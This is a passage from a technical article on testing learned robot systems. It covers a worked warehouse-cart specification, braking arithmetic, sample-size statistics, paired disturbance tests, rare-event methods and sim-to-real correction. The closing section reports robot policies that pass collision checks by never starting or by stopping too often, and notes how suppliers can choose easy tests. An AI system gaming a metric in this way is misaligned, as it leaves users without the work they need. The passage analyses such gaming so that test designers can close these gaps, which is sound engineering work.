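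Qin and colleagues also tested a safety filter that blocks dangerous commands. It removed at least 98% of the violations on five of six tasks, but success fell to zero on all six because the filter often discarded the arm's entire command. The filter did well on its own measure because that measure left out the task. A contract derived with the quotient would have covered the task, since it would have included the requirement on the whole robot.

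### The case for testing the whole robot

Contracts can only include interactions that someone has thought of. A test of the assembled robot also includes the interactions nobody thought of, and it works for any design. On the track, a single run from 20 cm would have shown that the first move breaks the estimator's assumption. The National Academies distinguish evaluating a learned model from evaluating the integrated system in its real surroundings, and describe methods for evaluating the integrated system as largely undeveloped. They also warn that small changes to data or configuration can greatly change the system's behaviour, which tests of single parts may miss.

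Whole-robot tests can miss the same fault if they start from the wrong places. The track robot's moves never exceed 8 cm when it starts anywhere within 14 cm, so a thousand runs from those starts would all succeed. After a failed run, it may also be unclear which part to repair.

Engineers can learn more from each run by recording whether every assumption held. Damera and colleagues count a failure against a part only if that part's assumption had held until then. In the failed run from 20 cm, the first violation is the controller's 10 cm move, so the team should cap the moves and need not retrain the estimator. The record can also show that a successful run was lucky. A robot that starts 18 cm away moves about 9 cm in its first step, which shakes the camera, but the camera may still happen to give a good estimate, and the robot then stops in the right place.

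## Writing and testing a complete definition for one robot

The definition below is for an invented warehouse cart, with invented numbers. The cart carries boxes at up to 1.5 metres per second. A neural network finds people and obstacles in the cart's camera images, and conventional software plans the route and controls the wheels.

### The definition

- System boundary: the cart, its load and one named version of its software, the hall with its floor, shelves and lamps, everyone and everything that moves there, and the employee who answers the cart's calls for help.
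- Operating conditions: a dry, level concrete floor, light between 50 and 500 lux (a bright office has about 500), loads of up to 40 kg, and at most ten people, who walk at up to 1.6 metres per second.
- Requirement: the cart delivers each box to the right station within 5 minutes, and it never touches a person, shelf or vehicle while it is moving.
- Detection distance at full speed: 1.6 metres for anything that stands still, and 4.5 metres for a person walking towards the cart.
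- Permitted failure probability: in each row of the table, fewer than 1% of runs may break any condition other than on-time delivery. Where the row requires a delivery, more than 90% of runs must deliver on time. Testers must show both with 95% confidence.

| Disturbance and its size | What must still hold | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full requirement | Not needed |
| Dim light, 50 to 150 lux | Full requirement, but with 8 minutes per delivery | Full speed within 10 seconds of normal light |
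| Camera turned by up to 3 degrees | Full requirement | Not needed |
| One of two aisles blocked | Full requirement, but with 8 minutes per delivery | New route within 20 seconds |
| Camera image frozen, for any length of time | The cart stops within 1.6 metres, without contact | Drives on within 30 seconds of a new image |
| One of two brakes fails, which halves the braking | No contact, and the cart parks in a marked bay within 2 minutes | Stays parked until repaired |
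| Radio link lost for up to 10 minutes | No contact, and the cart finishes its delivery and parks in a marked bay | Accepts a new order within 30 seconds of reconnection |
| Dim light and one failed brake | As for one failed brake | As for one failed brake |

The cart has to park in a bay when it loses the radio link because all the carts in the hall share that link and could otherwise block both aisles at once.

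A real buyer would need more entries. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) list 149 criteria for using general-purpose robot models in industry. They used a language model to help rate 324 robot models, and even the best met only a fraction of the criteria.

### Where the 1.6 metres come from

A cart that drives at speed v, reacts after a time t and then brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

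vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 1.5 m/s, it covers 0.45 metres during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Braking at 2 m/s² takes another 0.56 metres, so it needs about 1.01 metres in total.

That is enough only if both brakes work, but the table includes a failed brake, and a brake can fail during an emergency stop. With one brake, the robot decelerates at 1 m/s², which doubles the braking distance to 1.125 metres and raises the total to 1.58 metres. The definition rounds this up to 1.6. When both brakes work, this leaves about 0.59 metres to spare, which gives the software 0.39 seconds to detect that the camera has frozen.

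People who walk towards the cart need more room. With one brake, the cart takes 1.8 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walks up to 2.88 metres. The cart itself travels 1.58 metres, which brings the total to 4.46 metres, or about 4.5.

If the network can't recognise people from that far away in dim light, the cart can slow down. At half speed with one brake, it stops within 0.51 metres and only needs to detect an approaching person from about 2.2 metres away. This is why the definition allows 8 minutes per delivery in dim light.

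### How many runs the claim needs

Suppose the cart breaks a safety condition with probability p in each run, independently of all other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 1%, this chance drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 such runs. Gao and colleagues calculate that 20 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 13.9%, and 50 runs only those above 5.8%.

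Each row of the table needs its own 299 runs, so the eight rows take 2,392 runs. The same runs can test on-time delivery. For each row, at most 21 of the 299 deliveries may be late or incomplete, because a cart that is on time in only 90% of runs would meet that limit less than 5% of the time.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good carts. If the true failure rate is 0.1% in every row, ten times better than required, the cart has a 74% chance of passing any one row but only a 9% chance of passing all eight. The Clopper–Pearson method, which *CORE-RL* (2026) applies to learned policies, gives exact limits when some runs fail. To support the same claim of a failure rate below 1%, it allows one failure in 473 runs or two in 628. With 628 runs per row and two failures allowed, the good cart passes all eight rows about 81% of the time.

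Testers have to choose the number of runs in advance. If they plan 299 and extend the test to 473 after a single failure, a cart that fails in exactly 1% of runs passes 7.6% of the time instead of at most 5%. Testers who want to be able to stop early can use special sequential tests, since ordinary fixed-sample limits do not allow it, as Gao and colleagues point out.

The 1% limit is still lenient for collisions. A cart that makes 200 deliveries a day could meet it while hitting something almost twice a day. Showing that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p failure-free runs, so showing that a cart has less than one collision a year takes about three years of driving without a collision.

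### What weakens the count

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but Gao and colleagues note that runs can be related through a shared set-up or operator, or through continuous operation. Suppose low sun blinds the cart's camera on one day in 20, and every run on such a day fails. If testers do all 299 runs on one day, the cart has a 95% chance of passing, although it fails in 5% of runs overall. To show that fewer than 1% of days are bad, they would need to test on 299 different days.

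Retries can hide failures too. If testers repeat each failed run and count only the second attempt, a cart that fails in 10% of runs appears to fail in 1%. Restarting the whole series after every failure can also hide them. In ten attempts, a cart that fails in 1% of runs has a 40% chance of completing at least one series of 299 runs without a failure.

The result also applies only to the system that the testers ran. According to Gao and colleagues, changing how often a policy issues commands, or how many past observations it receives, creates a different system. Worn tyres or a newly coated floor can also invalidate the result, because both change the braking distance.

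Finally, the testers have to record the outcomes correctly. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran 1,340 episodes in which a real arm had to put a ball in a basket, and compared the operator's notes with the recordings. The notes did not match the recordings in 27 episodes. Of the 473 episodes the operator had marked as successes, 16 (3.4%) were failures. Records with errors of that size could not support a claim of less than 1%, so the cart's testers should also log contacts with a bumper sensor and check the video.

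### Testing the same situation twice

To measure how dim light affects the cart, testers can run each starting situation twice, once in normal light and once in dim light. This is more efficient than comparing 299 runs in normal light with 299 separate runs in dim light, because some routes are harder than others and that variation can hide a small effect.

*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulation with the VLA model GR00T N1.5. It used four household tasks, including washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet, each with 20 starting situations. The two runs in a pair had the same objects, starting state and random numbers for the policy. Without a disturbance, the robot succeeded in 59 of the 80 situations. The table shows four of the twelve disturbed conditions.

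| Disturbance | Successes out of 80 | Successes lost | Successes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reduced by 20% | 58 | 7 | 6 |
| External cameras turned by up to 2° | 59 | 4 | 4 |
| External cameras turned by up to 6° | 44 | 21 | 6 |
| Strongest blur | 0 | 59 | 0 |

With slightly less light, the total number of successes fell by only one, but 13 situations ended differently. Under the strongest blur, all 59 successes became failures, and the robot did not complete even the first step of its task in any of those runs.

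In a narrow sense, the light caused all 13 changes, because nothing else differed within a pair. But dimmer light may not have made the tasks harder. A slightly darker image can alter the first movement by a fraction of a millimetre, and the two runs can then diverge until one succeeds and the other fails. Different random numbers could have had the same effect in unchanged light. To measure how often random numbers alone change the outcome, testers need pairs of undisturbed runs with different random numbers, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

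Chance could explain all 13 changes. If the robot had a 90% chance of its usual outcome in each situation, two runs would differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), or in about 14 of 80 pairs. If the starting situation had no influence on the outcome, about 31 pairs would differ.

Repeated tests on Cowling's real arm also show large random variation. Cowling tested the same trained policies twice with the ball in the same places, and the outcome changed in 40 of 120 cases. If every episode had been an independent draw, one would expect 44 changes. The policies and task differed from those in *RoboCasa-Shift*, so these figures can't be subtracted from its 13 changes, but they show that outcomes can change often without any deliberate disturbance.

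The exact McNemar test checks whether a disturbance has an overall effect. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses it to compare robot policies. The test counts only the pairs whose outcome changed and checks whether the split between losses and gains is consistent with both being equally likely. A split of 7 to 6 is as even as 13 changes can be, and the split would have to be at least 11 to 2 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of a 59 to 0 split would be less than 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>.

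The 95% confidence interval for the effect of dimmer light runs from a gain of 7.5 percentage points to a loss of 10, so an even split doesn't show that the robot is robust to dimmer light. Even with pairs, 80 situations are too few to rule out a substantial loss. Without pairs, testers would have needed about 2.4 times as many runs for the same precision.

The trials in each pair also have to match. Simulators use a number called a seed to fix their random choices, but *Faster and Better?* (2026) found that RoboCasa, the software family on which *RoboCasa-Shift* builds, can generate different scenes for the same trial from the same seed. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by comparing the starting states directly. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published model with its published seeds and got results that differed by more than 27% on some tasks,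 possibly because the simulator draws light and shadows slightly differently each time.

In a real warehouse, testers can put the boxes back in the same places but can't repeat the sensor noise, so they should drive each route twice in normal light and once in dim light. Comparing the two normal-light runs shows how often the outcome changes by chance.

### Searching for failures

Random runs rarely include the worst combination of conditions. For the cart, this might be a person stepping out from behind a shelf just as the cart passes in dim light, carrying a heavy box at full speed. A search program can look for such combinations in simulation. It varies the timing, light and load, measures how close the cart comes to the person, and then tries conditions similar to those in the runs where it came closest.

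Testers can't estimate the cart's failure rate from a search, because the program looks for conditions that make the cart fail instead of drawing them at random from the conditions of use. If the cart fails in 40 of 200 search runs, this doesn't mean that it fails in 20% of deliveries. Likewise, 10,000 search runs without a failure don't show that the rate is below 0.03%, as 10,000 random runs would. The program may have used most of its runs on one harmless close call and never tested the part of the hall where the cart fails.

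Rare-event methods can estimate a probability from deliberately difficult runs by correcting for how often the difficult conditions occur. Suppose a person steps out in front of the cart in one delivery out of 1,000. Testers simulate 3,000 such encounters, and the cart touches the person in 30 of them. The estimated risk is 1% of 0.1%, or one contact in 100,000 deliveries. With random deliveries, the testers would have to simulate about 100,000 to see one such contact. But if people step out ten times as often as the testers assumed, the true risk is ten times as high. The estimate also leaves out contacts that happen in any other way.

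Another method, multilevel splitting, divides a rare failure into stages that are each more common. Suppose the cart comes within 1 metre of a person in 100 of 1,000 simulated runs. The program saves the simulation's state at those moments and starts 1,000 new runs from them, with new random events. In 10% of these, the distance falls below 0.5 metres. The program repeats the process twice more. If 10% of the third set of runs come within 0.2 metres and 10% of the fourth set end in contact, the estimated probability of contact is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000. This takes 4,000 runs, whereas 4,000 ordinary runs would have a 67% chance of containing no contact.

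Splitting depends on a simulator that can restore a saved moment exactly. *Faster and Better?* found that in some RoboCasa tasks, the software could score a saved success as a failure after reloading it, because it still used target positions from another scene. Splitting can also miss failures that skip the chosen stages. For example, stages based on the distance to people don't measure how close the cart is to hitting a shelf. The ISO/IEC draft on neural network robustness includes both rare-event simulation and splitting, and notes that such methods can find counterexamples but lack the guarantees of a sound formal proof.

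### From simulated to real runs

These methods need thousands of runs, usually in simulation, so testers have to know how well the simulator predicts the real robot's behavior. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real arm. Five VLA models performed tabletop tasks in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs, under changes to the images, layout, objects and instruction wording.

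The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results, where 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

| Simulator | Changed images | Changed layout | Changed wording | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not tested |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A simulator can therefore predict the effect of one disturbance well and another badly. VLA-Arena ranked the models correctly when the wording changed, but its ranking was useless when the images changed. It also showed layout changes as the most damaging, while unfamiliar objects did the most damage on the real arm, so engineers who relied on it might have worked on the wrong weakness. The correlations are uncertain because they compare only five models, with five real runs per model, task and type of change. Chance agreement is more likely with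 fewer models. Yang and colleagues found that four models came in the same order in *RoboLab* and in a real-world benchmark, but two unrelated orders of four models would match one time in 24.

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't provide the real failure rate. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated scenes from videos of real ones and reports an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real success, across seven tasks and five types of policy. If three carts succeed in 90%, 95% and 99% of real runs and in 30%, 35% and 39% of simulated ones, the correlation is exactly 1, although every simulated failure rate is 60 percentage points too high. The correlation can also be 1 when the simulated failure rates are too low.

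Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real runs to correct an estimate from simulation. Testers run the same situations in simulation and on the real robot, calculate the average difference (real minus simulated), and add it to the average of a much larger set of simulations. Suppose the cart delivers on time in 97% of 5,000 simulated routes. Testers choose 60 of these routes at random and drive them in the hall. The cart was on time in 57 of the 60 simulated runs but only 54 of the real ones, a difference of −5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 92%. The method also provides a valid confidence interval.

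In tests with a real arm, this correction reduced the number of real runs needed by more than 20% when the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.59, and by more than 25% when the correlation was 0.72. When the correlation was about −0.05, the correction did not reduce the number of runs.

The savings apply to average performance and help little with rare failures. If the cart fails in 1% of real runs, there is a 55% chance that 60 real runs will include no failures, so they may not reveal what the simulator leaves out. Testers still need 299 real runs per row, although simulation can suggest which conditions to include. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends that every report state how many paired real runs exist, if any. Without that information, a buyer can't tell whether anyone has checked the simulator.

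### How a poor robot could pass

A supplier who chooses the entries in a definition can make a poor robot pass, most simply by choosing easy disturbances. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, the same model had a net loss of one success when the light dropped by 20% and lost all its successes under the strongest blur, so a supplier could list the dimmer light and leave out the blur. Even if the definition fixes the range of light levels, testers could do all 299 dim-light runs at 150 lux, where the cart sees best. To prevent this, a buyer can measure the light in the hall for a month, set the range from those measurements and require a fixed share of runs at the dark end.

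The choice of tasks also affects the result. Wang and colleagues considered 16 tasks and kept the four in which the robot succeeded at least 12 times out of 20 without a disturbance. This makes sense for studying disturbances, because a success rate that is already low can't fall much further. In an acceptance test, the same rule would let a supplier drop the difficult routes.

A weak robot can also pass if the definition lets it use its fallback too freely. The ISO/IEC draft accepts organisational measures as a form of robustness, such as handing control to an operator when the system detects a disturbance. Suppose 50 carts each make 12 deliveries an hour and ask for help in 10% of them, and each call takes 5 minutes. The calls would take 5 hours of staff time every hour, which is full-time work for five people. The definition should therefore limit the number of calls, the staff time they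 take, and the places where a cart may wait.

A robot can also avoid collisions by hardly moving. In 282 of Cowling's 1,340 episodes, the arm never started its task. One type of policy failed to start in 106 of 110 episodes, probably because it had learned to imitate the pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, at the start of each demonstration. If the only requirement had been to avoid collisions, all 106 would have counted as passes. After Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, policies of this type failed to start in only 15 of 150 episodes. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026), mobile robots often collided or stopped early when researchers withheld their lidar readings.

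The warehouse cart could also avoid contact by stopping too often. With ten people in the hall, someone will often be walking towards it from less than 4.5 metres away, and a cart that stops every time may touch nobody but deliver very little. The requirement that more than 90% of deliveries arrive on time rules this out. Buyers can also ask for the number of contacts per completed delivery instead of per run. A cart that touches something in 0.5% of its runs but completes only half of them makes one contact for every 100 deliveries.
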